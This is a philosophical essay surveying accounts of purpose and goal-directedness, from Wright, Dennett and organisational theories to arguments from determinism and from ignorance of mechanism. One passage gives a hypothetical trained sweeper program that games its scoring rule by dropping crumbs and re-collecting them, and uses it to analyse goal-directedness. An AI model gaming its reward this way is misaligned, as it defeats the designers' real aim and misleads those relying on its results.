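This matters because Wright thought we extend talk of goals from people to other animals by metaphor, keeping the idea that behaviour occurs because of its effects and dropping the reference to a purpose in someone's mind. If human action doesn't occur because of its effects in that sense, the metaphor has nothing to carry over. Nissen also thinks the evidence is against Wright's claim that we drop the reference to purpose.

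He also argues that Wright has not removed the threat of backwards causation for animals. The moth example suggests a reply, because the causes of the moth's drop all lie in the past, in earlier drops and their results. But anyone who gives this reply must accept that whether this drop saves the moth does not help explain why it dropped.

Impossible goals are also a problem for Wright's account. Suppose an explorer sails to Florida to find the fountain of youth. Since there is no fountain, sailing to Florida doesn't tend to bring about finding it. We also can't say that he is doing what his goal requires, because nothing about the goal requires him to look in Florida rather than Cuba. Nissen concludes that Wright can't account for behaviour that is directed at an impossible goal and not required for it.

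Together, these objections are strong reasons not to apply the analysis to people, who act on beliefs that may be false. They are weaker objections to it as an account of what selection and learning produce in animals that could not have the explorer's thoughts. Capraru has since proposed a single analysis of functions that come from evolution and those that come from human intentions, but a theory of functions does not have to explain what a person like the explorer is trying to do.

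### Reasons that no one has represented

A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes its foster parents' eggs out of the nest. The point is to get all the food the foster parents bring. The chick doesn't know this, and nobody designed its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such a point a free-floating rationale, a reason for a trait that may exist without anyone having represented it. In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse describes Dennett's view that organisms have reasons for what they do even if they can't represent those reasons to themselves or give them to others.

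Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, takes his title from a nineteenth-century critic who complained that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin discovered exactly this. He compares it with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. On his view, natural selection produced well-designed creatures long before any of them could work out the reasons for their design.

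Dennett says that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists. A critic could agree and still find the rationales redundant. If cuckoos that threw out eggs got more food and left more offspring, that history already explains why cuckoos do it now. The rationale isn't a further cause, but it identifies which effect of throwing out eggs mattered, since doing so also tires the chick and makes a mess under the tree.

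A free-floating rationale resembles a normative reason, because neither depends on the agent knowing about it. It is less clear whom the rationale favours. Pacific salmon swim back to spawn in the streams where they hatched. Selection favoured the journey because it produced more young salmon, but the adult that makes it gains nothing and dies exhausted.

### Systems whose parts maintain one another

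In another tradition, living things have purposes of their own because of how they are organised now, whatever their history. Immanuel Kant called organisms natural purposes. As Nahas explains the idea, each part of an organism is both a means and an end of the others. A tree grows leaves, for example, and the leaves feed the tree. In a watch, one wheel moves another, but the wheels don't make one another or replace a broken one.

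Kant treated this idea as a principle for studying nature, but supporters of the organisational approach think it describes a real feature of organisms. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, they also depart from Kant by giving self-organisation priority over design.

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an organism has purposes because its activity helps to determine the conditions of its own existence. They require a system to do this by constraining itself. They define a constraint as a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an artery channels blood. This requirement excludes causal loops such as the water cycle, in which rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and the sea supplies the clouds.

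An organism has what these theorists call closure when its constraints, in the words of Montévil and Mossio (2015), "both depend on and contribute to maintaining each other". For example, the heart pumps blood through the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart muscle alive. This suggests why success matters for an organism. If its parts stop working, it dies, whereas a thermostat lasts about as long whether or not the room is warm.

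In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) doubts that such accounts can exclude everything they should. His main example is autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction makes products that speed up the same reaction. He argues that it has the defining features of autopoiesis, an earlier theory of self-producing systems, without being teleological. Closure is a stricter condition, but he doesn't think it provides the norms by which a purposeful system succeeds or fails. Mossio and Bich acknowledge that simpler self-organising systems remain controversial. A candle flame is one of these, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns.

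Closure also fits organs better than behaviour. A cat waiting at a mousehole isn't producing any part of its body. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, now thinks the idea of closure was too narrow because it focused on self-production. He starts instead from a living system's ability to maintain itself by controlling its internal workings and behaviour. This covers the cat's hunting, since the cat has to eat, but it doesn't obviously cover the salmon, or a man who gives up his evenings to learn bell-ringing.

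Nahas avoids this problem by separating what makes something an agent from what its goals are. The man might be able to have purposes because he maintains himself, without self-maintenance being the purpose of everything he does. Nahas proposes that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many activities across its life cycle. Swimming upstream to spawn is part of a salmon's way of life, even though the salmon dies at the end.

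### Whether someone has to benefit

Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal at least partly because nothing benefits from its return to the bottom of the bowl. He imagines a creature with an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl, and some people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to test the surface's stability. The marble moves exactly as before, but now its return to the bottom helps someone and contributes to a goal. Placing the marble in a larger and more complicated system isn't enough, since a solar system is large and complicated but need not have any goals.

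Bedau holds that something is good for a plant if it promotes or is part of the plant's own interests, regardless of what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Bedau says that explaining this difference would take a theory of value, which he doesn't offer. The organisational approach might help explain it, since the parts of a plant maintain one another in a way that the parts of a whirlpool do not.

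Having a benefit is not enough to give a thing a purpose. A pebble that rolls into a hollow may shelter a beetle, but it didn't roll there to shelter it. Bedau says only that value must play an appropriate role. Wright's analysis suggests that this role might be to help explain why the thing is there or does what it does. The benefit helps explain this for the organ of balance, if it evolved, and for the marble that people use as an instrument, but not for the pebble.

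It is also doubtful that a purpose requires a benefit. A smoker who walks through the rain to buy cigarettes has a purpose, although cigarettes are bad for him. Nissen, in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, found an ambiguity in another account that relied on goodness. "Good" means desired when we talk about people's purposes, but beneficial when we talk about the functions of organs. Bedau has to choose between the same two meanings, and he has trouble with the smoker if he means beneficial and with the plant if he means desired.

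### A thermostat, a dog, a program and a cat made by lightning

Four cases show where these accounts disagree:

- A thermostat keeps a family's living room at 20 degrees.
- A collie herds sheep. For generations, breeders mated the dogs that herded best.
- A program controls a simulated floor sweeper. During training, it scored a point for every crumb it collected, and an automatic procedure made whatever had raised its score more likely to happen again.
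- Lightning strikes a swamp and, by an enormous coincidence, the mud forms a cat that is identical, molecule for molecule, to one crouching at a mousehole nearby. (Davidson once imagined a duplicate of himself that came about in this way.)

| Case | Does it act because of past effects? (Wright) | Do its parts maintain one another? (Organisational approach) | Who benefits? (Bedau) |
|---|---|---|---|
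| Thermostat | Yes, because people chose it for its effects | No | The family |
| Collie | Yes, through breeding and learning | Yes | The farmer, and often the dog |
| Trained program | Yes, through training | No | Its users, if anyone |
| Chance duplicate | Not at first | Yes | The cat |

The thermostat has a purpose on Wright's analysis because someone installed it for what it does, and on Bedau's account because the family benefits. On both views, this purpose can count as derived. If the family moves away and leaves the heating on, the thermostat still has a purpose on Wright's analysis, since it is still there because of what it does, but not on Bedau's account, since nobody benefits any longer. On the organisational approach, it never had a purpose of its own, because holding the temperature does nothing to maintain the thermostat.

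The accounts differ most clearly on the duplicate cat. It can starve, and its heart and lungs keep each other going, so it passes both tests that concern its present condition. On Wright's analysis, it isn't crouching in order to catch a mouse, because neither it nor any ancestor has ever caught one. Its heart isn't for pumping blood either. Philosophers who define functions by history, including Millikan, accept this result.

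In the seventeenth century, William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing anything about natural selection. *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* contrasts Wright with Robert Cummins, who held that a trait's function doesn't depend on whether selection favoured it. Hennig (2011) points out in *Teleonomy* that we must be able to identify something as directed at an end before we can explain how it came to be so.

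A defender of the historical view can reply that how we recognise a purpose differs from what makes it a purpose. Okasha makes this point against Nagel, who had argued that Mayr's programs could not be what makes a process goal-directed, because we can't observe them. Likewise, people recognised water before they knew any chemistry. This is a good reply to the example of Harvey, but it is less convincing for the duplicate, which still seems to be waiting for a mouse even though we know its whole history. In any case, the disagreement may not last long. If the duplicate catches a mouse and returns to the same hole because of it, its second crouch meets Wright's conditions.

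The trained program has the history that the duplicate lacks. According to *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Skinner thought selection by consequences could occur in machines made by living things. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* warns that theories based on selection apply only imperfectly to artificial systems, where engineers control the selection. But breeders controlled the selection of collies, and experimenters decide which lever gives a rat sugar, and we don't conclude that these animals have no purposes of their own.

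A program can also acquire a purpose that its engineers did not give it. Suppose the sweeper learns to drop crumbs and pick them up again, so that it scores many times from each crumb. It drops them because doing so has tended to raise its score, so the dropping has a purpose on Wright's analysis. The engineers wanted a clean floor and did not intend this purpose, although they wrote the scoring rule that produced it. On Bedau's account, it is hard to see how the dropping could be goal-directed, because it benefits neither the users nor the program. That verdict seems wrong if the sweeper will go round obstacles to reach a crumb it has just dropped, since such behaviour can be directed at something even if nobody gains from it.

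The collie differs from the program in having a life that can go well or badly. Herding may do little to keep the dog alive, apart from getting it fed by the farmer, but a collie shut in a flat all day with nothing to do may well be miserable. If the sweeper never collected another crumb, its engineers might be annoyed, but on both Bedau's account and the organisational approach, nothing would have gone badly for the program.

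## Arguments that determinism rules out purpose, and the replies

On Wright's analysis, a moth that drops in order to escape a bat does so because dropping has helped moths escape before. This could be true even if physical law had fixed every moth's movements since the beginning of the universe. Yet many people have thought that determinism would leave no room for purposes. Some argue that purposes would have to act backwards from the future. Others argue that if an action has a complete physical cause, there is nothing left for a purpose to explain, or that an animal can't try to do something if the past has already settled what will happen.

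### Whether goals act from the future

If explaining an event means citing its causes, then saying that the woman is running to get home seems to cite her getting home as a cause of her running, even though it comes later. But in a deterministic world, the state of things before she starts running already fixes what she does next, so a later cause would make no difference.

In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) tries to define the sort of goal-directedness that modern science supposedly got rid of. One candidate is this picture of purpose, on which a future goal causes the activity leading to it. That would make it clear why goals explain behaviour, since they would explain it as other causes do. Kodaj rejects the idea for a reason he takes from John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan. Events that never happen can't cause anything, so if goals were future causes, every goal-directed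 process would reach its goal. Suppose a foetus's development is goal-directed, and an accident ends it at three months. The development was still for the sake of something, but there is no later stage that could have caused it.

One could say instead that the cause is a merely possible event, the birth that would have followed if there had been no accident. Kodaj answers that things that don't actually exist have no causal powers, which is why a child who is afraid of the bogeyman can stop worrying once she knows he isn't there.

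So an explanation by purpose should not cite the outcome as a cause. In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it as requiring a cause later than its effect. When scientists rejected such causes, they also stopped recognising the importance of purpose, which Rosenblueth and colleagues considered unfortunate. Their own definition relies instead on a thing's present error. A thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects for the gap between 20 and the room's current temperature, whether or not the room ever reaches 20.

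The paper concludes that, on this definition, "teleology is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". A homing torpedo and a roulette wheel can both obey deterministic laws, but only the torpedo is controlled by its own errors.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow said that causality was beyond the scope of their essay and that purposefulness, as they defined it, was independent of causality. So to answer the argument fully, we have to add that the present error is among the causes of the correction, which is plainly true of a thermostat. Wright's followers can point instead to the earlier escapes of moths. The woman on the platform was thinking of home before she started to run, so none of these explanations needs a cause from the future.

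The argument also has little to do with determinism. An event after midnight can't cause someone to run before midnight in an indeterministic world either, so if purposes needed future causes, indeterminism would not make them possible.

### A neural cause for every movement

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a complete theory of the human nervous system. Under its laws, whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement. The theory would explain and predict every movement of our bodies except those caused by an outside push or pull, and it would never mention desires, intentions or purposes. Malcolm used "mechanism" for the view that some such theory is true.

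His example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof, the same errand that Mele gave to Norm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the theory is true, the man's neural states are sufficient to make him move up the ladder as he does.
2. If they are sufficient, he would have moved in exactly this way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. If he would have moved in this way without the intention, the intention does not explain his movements.
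4. So if the theory is true, nobody's intentions or purposes ever explain how they move.

Malcolm compares this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric device opens the door. The device would have opened it whatever he did, so he didn't open the door. If a second device turned the knob independently of his hand, he didn't turn the knob either. The neural theory explains the motion of his hand without reference to his intention, so Malcolm thinks the man must also give up the claim that he moved his hand.

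One reply is that the neural theory might be a deeper account of what we already say about people, just as a law that going without food makes people hungry might depend on a more basic law about starved cells. Malcolm denied that explanations by purpose could depend on neural laws in this way. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing stands in the way or puts him off, then he climbs. If he didn't, we would conclude that he didn't really want the hat. Malcolm took this principle to be true because of what "want" means, so no discovery about the brain could explain or refute it. A discovery could show at most that the principle applies to nobody. But even if the principle is true by definition, it isn't true by definition that this man wants his hat, and that could well depend on his brain.

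Malcolm argued that stating something is an intentional act, so anyone who stated that mechanism is true would provide a counterexample to it. He therefore did not conclude that people have no intentions. He wrote that a mechanist's motto ought to be "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent." He granted that this argument doesn't prove mechanism false. In a postscript, he admitted that he had not really proved that a complete neural explanation and a complete purposive one are incompatible, and he hoped that someone would produce a convincing defence of their compatibility.

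### Two explanations of one climb

Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm almost at once. As Kim (1993) presents the reply in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*, Goldman considers a case in which a law of nature links a psychological event to a physiological one, so that each occurs if and only if the other does. If such a law links the man's desire for his hat to a state of his brain, the brain state can be sufficient for his climb. But it doesn't follow that he would have climbed without the desire, because without it he would not have been in that brain state.

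A bank's computer shows why Malcolm's second step fails. When a payment goes through, the state of the computer's memory is enough to send it. It doesn't follow that the payment would have gone through if the customer's account had been empty, since the memory would then have been in a different state. In Malcolm's door example, by contrast, the hidden device would have opened the door whether or not the man turned the knob, so his turning it explains nothing. To make the cases parallel, Malcolm would have to show that the man's brain would have been in the same state even if he had not wanted his hat, which the neural theory doesn't imply.

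Malcolm objected to the view that only a law of nature links intentions to brain states. If that were so, he argued, the law could have been different, and the brain state that makes people climb could always have come with an intention not to climb. Everyone might then have done the opposite of what they intended, which is absurd. But this shows at most that we wouldn't call a state an intention not to climb if it regularly led to climbing, not that a brain state can't be an intention.

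Kim also thought that Goldman had left something unexplained. If the desire and the brain state are each sufficient for the climb, the climb seems to be overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two gunmen shoot at the same moment. Kim found it extremely odd to suppose that every action has two sufficient causes. Goldman could answer that a law links the desire and the brain state, unlike the two shots. But the more he relies on the law, the less plausible it is that he has given two independent explanations. It is also unclear why the desire and the brain state aren't just two parts of a single cause. And the desire can hardly move the man's muscles directly, since it must work through his nerves.

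Kim's solution was a principle of explanatory exclusion, that no event has more than one explanation that is both complete and independent. The abstract of a Spanish-language publication of the paper, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), says that the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation. The principle excludes only the case where both are complete and independent of each other. Kim held that the puzzle disappears once we see that the desire and the brain state are identical, or that one depends on the other. So his principle threatens only the view that a desire can produce an action without the brain.

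But if the desire merely depends on the brain, the neurons alone may seem to cause the action. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers this kind of worry by arguing that a cause must make a difference to its effect. This requires two things: the effect would not have happened without the cause, and it would still have happened in similar circumstances with the cause present. When List raises his arm in a committee to vote "yes", his intention meets both conditions. The exact state of every neuron in his brain fails the first, because his arm would still have gone up if one neuron had fired a moment later. The intention therefore explains the action better here, just as the pigeon pecked because the card was red and not because it was scarlet.

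A critic might argue that an intention cannot lift an arm, because only physical forces can and an intention exerts none of its own. But having money in an account exerts no force of its own either, and it still makes a difference to whether a payment goes through.

Malcolm described mechanism as an application of determinism, but the worry about complete explanations doesn't depend on determinism. If the brain works partly by chance, a complete neural theory would give the probability of each movement, and one could still ask what is left for a person's intention to explain.

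### Explanations that answer different questions

Malcolm assumed that an intention can explain a movement only by helping to bring it about. Teleological realists reject this assumption, so they can answer him more directly. On their view, a physiologist explains how the man's legs came to move, while "to get his hat" gives his purpose in climbing. The two explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions.

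Malcolm knew a similar reply from Melden, who held that explanations by purpose explain actions while physiological ones explain bodily movements. Malcolm answered that the two explanations still conflict if we offer both for the same occurrence of a man climbing a ladder. In *On Kim's exclusion principle*, Campbell and Moore (2009) also find that no standard version of the claim that the two explanations explain different things entirely succeeds against Kim. But they don't side with Kim, and argue that he can keep his principle only if he gives up his long-standing criticism of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental facts depend on physical facts without being identical to them.

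The realist can say that there is only one climb to explain, and that we can ask different questions about it. *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) develops an account of explanation by purpose that is meant to be consistent with the completeness of mechanism. On this account, every scientific explanation must provide an invariance relation (roughly, a connection that holds steady while other things vary) and a description that makes the connection clear. In the ladder case, there is a steady connection between where the hat lands and where the man puts the ladder. If the hat had blown into a tree, he would have leaned the ladder against the tree.

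A scientist with Malcolm's complete theory could work this out as well, by calculating what the man's brain would do if light from the tree reached his eyes. She would have to repeat this for every place the hat might land, and each time she would find the ladder under the hat. "He is after his hat" describes what all these calculations have in common, and having a complete theory doesn't make that description false.

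But the two questions can't be wholly unrelated, as another of Malcolm's examples shows. A boy runs after a ball, and a technician explains and predicts every movement of his limbs from the states of his nervous system, without regard to where the ball is. If the technician's equipment were moving the boy along a fixed route, he would not be running to get the ball. So facts about causes can show that an explanation by purpose is false. But in the ordinary case, the technician can leave out the ball only because the boy has seen it, so his neural states already depend on its position. If the ball had bounced the other way, his neural states would have been different, and so would his path.

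### Trying, and what is already settled

Babcock and McShea illustrate the last argument with acorns, most of which end up as food for squirrels. They suggest that it makes sense to say an acorn aims at becoming an oak because it may not become one. If every acorn became an oak no matter what, the word "aim" would have no point. This is the same worry as the one about the lion and the gazelle, since determinism seems to make every outcome necessary.

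If "may not" means that acorns often fail, or that this one would have failed if a squirrel had found it, determinism is no obstacle, since both can be true in a deterministic world. The argument depends on the stronger claim that this acorn might or might not have become an oak with the past exactly as it was. Trying, at least, doesn't seem to require that. The explorer who looked for the fountain of youth was trying to find it, although he was certain to fail. A grandmaster who plays a beginner tries to win, although she is almost certain to succeed. If her success turned out to be completely certain, it would be odd to conclude that she had not been trying.

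Helen Steward makes a stronger argument, which is about acting and not just trying. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues roughly as follows:

1. When an animal acts, it settles something at that moment, such as whether and how its body will move.
2. An animal can't settle what is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, everything was settled long before there were any animals.
4. So if determinism is true, no animal ever acts.

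Steward means this to cover many animals besides people. A cat walking across a room moves its own legs, but it does not make its heart beat in the same sense. The cat must have the power not to walk, though it needn't weigh reasons for and against walking. Like Malcolm, Steward uses her argument in reverse. She is sure that animals act, so she concludes that determinism is false.

If she is right, a cat in a deterministic world never crosses a room in order to reach its bowl, because it never does anything. But her argument doesn't apply to goals that don't involve acting. A thermostat can have 20 degrees as its goal without settling anything in her sense. It would be surprising if determinism took away the purposes of cats but not the goals of thermostats.

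The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defends a related view in *Free Agents* (2023). He thinks the lowest-level physical events leave the future partly open, and that the organisation of a living thing can then help determine what happens. In his view, animals use random events in the brain, for example to behave less predictably or to come up with new options, and then select among the options in light of their goals. He doesn't regard the random events themselves as free choices.

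### A bacterium looking for food

Babcock and McShea ask what a goal-directed thing has to be free from, and they answer with what they call field theory. A field is a physical structure that surrounds smaller things and guides them from wherever they are within it. When a nutrient spreads through pond water, for example, its concentration forms a field for a bacterium. The bacterium needs machinery to sense the nutrient and swim, but Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside it contains information about where the food is. On their view, the guidance in a goal-directed system always comes from a field outside the thing it guides. Plasticity and persistence are signs of this guidance but do not define it.

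Real bacteria swim in a straight line for a while, which biologists call a run, then tumble and set off in a random new direction. They make progress towards food because their runs last longer when its concentration is rising.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a bacterium can only move up or down the gradient, and that after each tumble it is equally likely to do either. It covers one unit of distance a second, and runs for three seconds when it is going up but only one second when it is going down. Its average progress per run is

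½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit

After a hundred runs, it will typically be about 100 units closer to the food, although about half of its runs went the wrong way. If every run lasted two seconds instead, its average progress would be zero.

Babcock and McShea count any movement that is independent of a field as free with respect to that field. They distinguish three sources of such freedom:

- Lateral freedom comes from collisions with things of about the same size, as when a grain of sand turns the bacterium around.
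- Field-overlap freedom comes from a second field. Their example is a beach ball that floats down a river until the wind blows it back upstream. A current in the pond could do the same to the bacterium.
- Autonomous freedom comes from inside. The molecular machinery of the bacterium produces the tumbles and the direction of each new run, regardless of where the food is.

The extra length of the upward runs is not free with respect to the nutrient, because the nutrient controls it.

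All of this could happen in a deterministic world. Mechanics could fix the path of the sand grain, and chemistry could fix every tumble. The tumbles would still be independent of the nutrient, so the bacterium could still go the wrong way and recover. Babcock and McShea make the same point with two self-driving cars, both of which may be deterministic. One takes its route from satellites and uses its own sensors to steer around potholes. The other follows movements programmed in advance for every trip from any of a thousand starting points to any of a thousand destinations. If a pothole knocks the second car sideways, it does nothing to correct its course, so only the first car shows persistence.

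This is a good reply to the argument about acorns. To aim at something, a thing must be able to go off course and correct its course, and a deterministic thing can do that. The drawback is that the reply also counts very simple systems as teleological. A ball that rolls down a funnel has lateral freedom, because bumps in the surface deflect it, and Babcock and McShea accept that it is teleological to some degree. They would presumably say the same of the marble in a bowl, which other theorists worked hard to exclude. They also count a bus passenger as free with respect to the bus when another passenger stumbles into him, although they admit that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by freedom.

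Steward objects that if determinism is true, the past fixes what an animal does. Field theory does not meet this objection, because a bacterium can be independent of a nutrient without being independent of the past. If determinism is true, events before the bacterium existed already ensured that it would tumble when it did. Babcock and McShea expect this objection. They say their account of freedom will be "a nonstarter" for libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Babcock and McShea side with compatibilists, who think that people can be free in a deterministic world if their actions have the right source within them. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

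To answer Steward, a compatibilist has to explain how a lion can settle anything if the past has already fixed what it will do. One answer is that the lion's swerve settles whether the gazelle escapes, because the gazelle would have got away without it. Steward can reply that this is also true of a domino in the middle of a row, which only passes on what the first push began. But unlike the domino, the lion watches the gazelle and changes course when the gazelle does, and this difference remains even if determinism is true. It is doubtful that this difference allows the lion to settle anything in Steward's sense, but it does seem enough to make it true that the lion is running in order to catch the gazelle.

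### Alternatives at the level of agency

List agrees with Steward that a free agent must have alternatives, but he thinks a deterministic computer could have them. He also requires that a free agent act on something like beliefs and desires, and that these states control what it does.

He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. If we describe a deterministic computer by the state of every circuit, only one thing can happen next. If we describe it by what it represents and what it is trying to achieve, the description may leave several possibilities open. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork where both branches are equally good ways to the address. Its program turns it left if an internal counter is even and right if the counter is odd. If the counter is at 6, the robot will turn left. But when we describe the robot as an agent, we say only that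 it is at the fork, is trying to reach the address and has the information that both branches lead there. That description fits either turn, so at this level the robot could turn right.

List takes such alternatives seriously because explaining an action as a choice requires them. When economists explain why a shopper bought one thing rather than another, they assume that she had options, compared them and picked one. A choice can be predictable. List's friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

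Having alternatives at one level of description is not enough to make something an agent, since even a tossed coin has them. If we say only that someone has tossed it, it could land either way, even if its exact speed and spin fix the result. List recognises that systems of all sorts can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. He doesn't ascribe free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choices. He would ascribe it to a more complex system only if treating the system as making choices explained its behaviour clearly better.

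Steward could object that the counter was at 6 all along, so the robot was never going to turn right, and that omitting the counter from a description doesn't make the future open. List's answer is that she is looking for alternatives at the wrong level. They disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means. List's account at least shows how someone can believe that choosing requires options without expecting gaps in the laws of physics.

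### One robot and two sources of numbers

To see what randomness itself contributes, imagine a small robot that crawls along a straight pipe at one metre a second to find a gas leak. It uses the bacterium's method. A random number sets its direction for each run, and it keeps going for three seconds if the gas is getting stronger but only one second if it is getting weaker.

On Monday, the numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that produces a random-looking sequence but always the same one from the same starting number. On Tuesday, the engineers replace the generator with a detector that registers the decay of radioactive atoms, and change nothing else. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determines these new numbers. On both days, the robot moves an average of one metre closer to the leak per run until it is nearby, and if someone pushes it back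 down the pipe, it works its way up again.

If determinism rules out purposes, the robot can't have had one on Monday. It's hard to see how it could have acquired one on Tuesday, when its numbers came from decaying atoms, because the decay has no connection with the gas. The robot gets to the leak because it runs for longer when the gas is getting stronger, and that part of the program is the same on both days. If the engineers made every run last two seconds, the robot would wander up and down the pipe without getting anywhere on average, whichever source its numbers came from. Similarly, connecting a roulette wheel to a radioactive source would make it harder to predict but wouldn't give it a goal.

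Suppose the engineers recorded Tuesday's numbers. On Wednesday, they put the robot back where it started, with the same gas in the pipe, and feed it the recorded numbers in the same order. It gets the same readings and makes the same movements. On Tuesday, each choice of direction was open until an atom decayed, but on Wednesday the recording fixed every choice in advance. It is hard to believe that the robot was looking for the leak on only one of these days. On either day, it would still have found the leak if the leak had been elsewhere in the pipe.

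The replies to the other arguments also work equally well on all three days. The robot always responds to present readings of the gas, never to a future event. A complete physical account of its movements on Tuesday would include the atoms that decayed, but would leave no more for a purpose to explain than on Monday. Babcock and McShea's autonomous freedom depends on the source of the numbers being inside the robot, not on true randomness. If a laboratory sent the robot truly random numbers by radio, its changes of direction would be just as random but would no longer come from within.

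Randomness can still be useful to something that has a purpose. A poker program that decides when to bluff by a formula will start to lose if an opponent works out the formula, and using a radioactive source to time its bluffs would prevent this. This is one way to understand Mitchell's claim that animals make use of noise. But the program was already playing to win before anyone connected it to the source, and the randomness only helps it win.

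Steward can accept all this, since she thinks an open future is necessary for action but not sufficient. She could say that the robot is not an agent on any of the three days, and that on Tuesday the atoms, not the robot, settled which way it went. A case with two lions is harder for her. Suppose chance events in the first lion's brain affect how it hunts, while the second has a fixed sequence of events in their place, like Wednesday's numbers. Both watch the gazelle, swerve when it turns and pounce at the same moment. Steward has to say that only the first lion is hunting. She can point out that the first could have held back even with everything up to that moment the same, whereas the second could not. That difference may matter to whether a lion is free, but it is much less clear why it should matter to whether the lion is chasing the gazelle in order to eat it.

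## Whether talk of purpose only reflects ignorance of the mechanism

Someone who accepts that a lion in a deterministic world can hunt may still doubt that its purpose is a fact about the lion. Perhaps we say that it wants to eat the gazelle only because we can't follow what is happening in its brain. The same suspicion applies to people and machines, and it would remain even if the world involved chance. Set out in steps, the argument is:

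1. We speak of a thing's purposes where we do not know its mechanism.
2. As we learn the mechanism, such talk fades.
3. So talk of purposes describes our ignorance and not the thing.

Some ordinary claims do reflect only our ignorance of a mechanism. Before a coin lands, we say it has an even chance of coming up heads. If a machine measured the coin's speed and spin and calculated that it would land tails, we would withdraw the claim, because it reflected how little we knew about the toss. If claims about purpose are like this, we should withdraw them too once we fully understand the mechanism.

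### Spinoza's falling stone

The argument goes back at least to Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677). In the appendix to Part I, he asks why people believe that everything in nature exists for an end. They are born ignorant of causes, he says, but aware of wanting what is useful to them. Because they act for ends themselves, they look for the end of whatever puzzles them and stop asking once they have found one. If nobody can tell them the end, they imagine what would have led them to bring the thing about. They notice that eyes are useful for seeing and the sun for giving light, and suppose that someone made these things for them. They then have to explain storms and diseases by saying that the gods are angry.

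Spinoza's example is a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. His opponents say that it fell in order to kill him. If you answer that the wind was blowing and the man was on his way to see a friend, they ask why the wind was blowing just then, and why the friend had invited him. They keep asking until you can name no further cause and take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

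This is a good objection to that way of arguing, since not knowing where the wind came from is no evidence that anyone was steering the stone. But we can tell that the stone wasn't aimed at the man without knowing the wind's origin, because the stone would have landed in the same place if he had crossed the street. A murderer on the roof would have moved along the parapet and dropped it somewhere else. Knowing more about the causes would make this difference between the two deaths clearer.

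Spinoza says that people do everything for the sake of what is useful to them, and that their mistake is to think nature also acts for ends. He also says that they believe they are free because they are aware of their desires but not of what causes them. So he attributes two beliefs to ignorance, that nature has purposes and that people have free will. It would take further reasons to show that talk of human purposes, such as a woman's purpose in running for a train, also reflects only ignorance.

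In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant treated purpose in nature as a regulative principle, which guides inquiry, and not as a constitutive one, which would describe the objects of inquiry. On his view, an anatomist who finds an unfamiliar gland should assume that it is there for something, because this leads her to look for what it does. But she isn't entitled to conclude that nature really has such a purpose, or that it has none.

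Kant also expected the need for this principle to last. Given the kind of understanding humans have, he thought it absurd to hope that a second Newton would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. Spinoza saw talk of nature's purposes as an error that knowledge would remove, whereas Kant saw it as a method we can't do without. Neither thought that the usefulness of such talk showed it to be true.

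### An engineer who knows how it works

An engineer who makes thermostats knows how they work. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, until it closes a switch that turns on the boiler. She can predict exactly when this will happen, and she still says the device is for keeping a room at the temperature on the dial. Learning how the strip bends gave her no reason to withdraw this claim. She also needs the purpose to call an oversensitive thermostat defective, since it obeys the same physical laws as a good one.

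People can also know how a thing is made without knowing its purpose. Archaeologists have found more than a hundred hollow bronze objects from the Roman period, each with twelve faces, a hole in every face and a knob at every corner. They have no hidden workings, and anyone can measure one and cast a copy, but nobody knows what they were for. Conversely, most people couldn't explain why ice is slippery, but they don't suppose that its slipperiness has a purpose.

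So the first premise is false in general, and the second is true in some cases. Kodaj quotes Hobbes's mockery of the philosophers who said that heavy things fall because they endeavour to be below, as if stones could know where they would like to be. Nobody explains falling that way now. One reason is that a stone does not behave as if it were trying to get lower. It will drop into a bucket and stay there, even when it could have got further down by going round. In contrast, finding out how the heart pumps blood made physiologists more confident about what the heart is for. Whether we continue to attribute a purpose to something therefore depends on what we learn about its mechanism, not on how much we learn.

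A defender of the argument could say that the engineer is really talking about the people who make and buy thermostats. Even so, the thermostat has at least a purpose derived from those people, and someone who understands its mechanism can still say so. It is a separate question whether the engineer would find it useful to say that the thermostat itself wants or believes something.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

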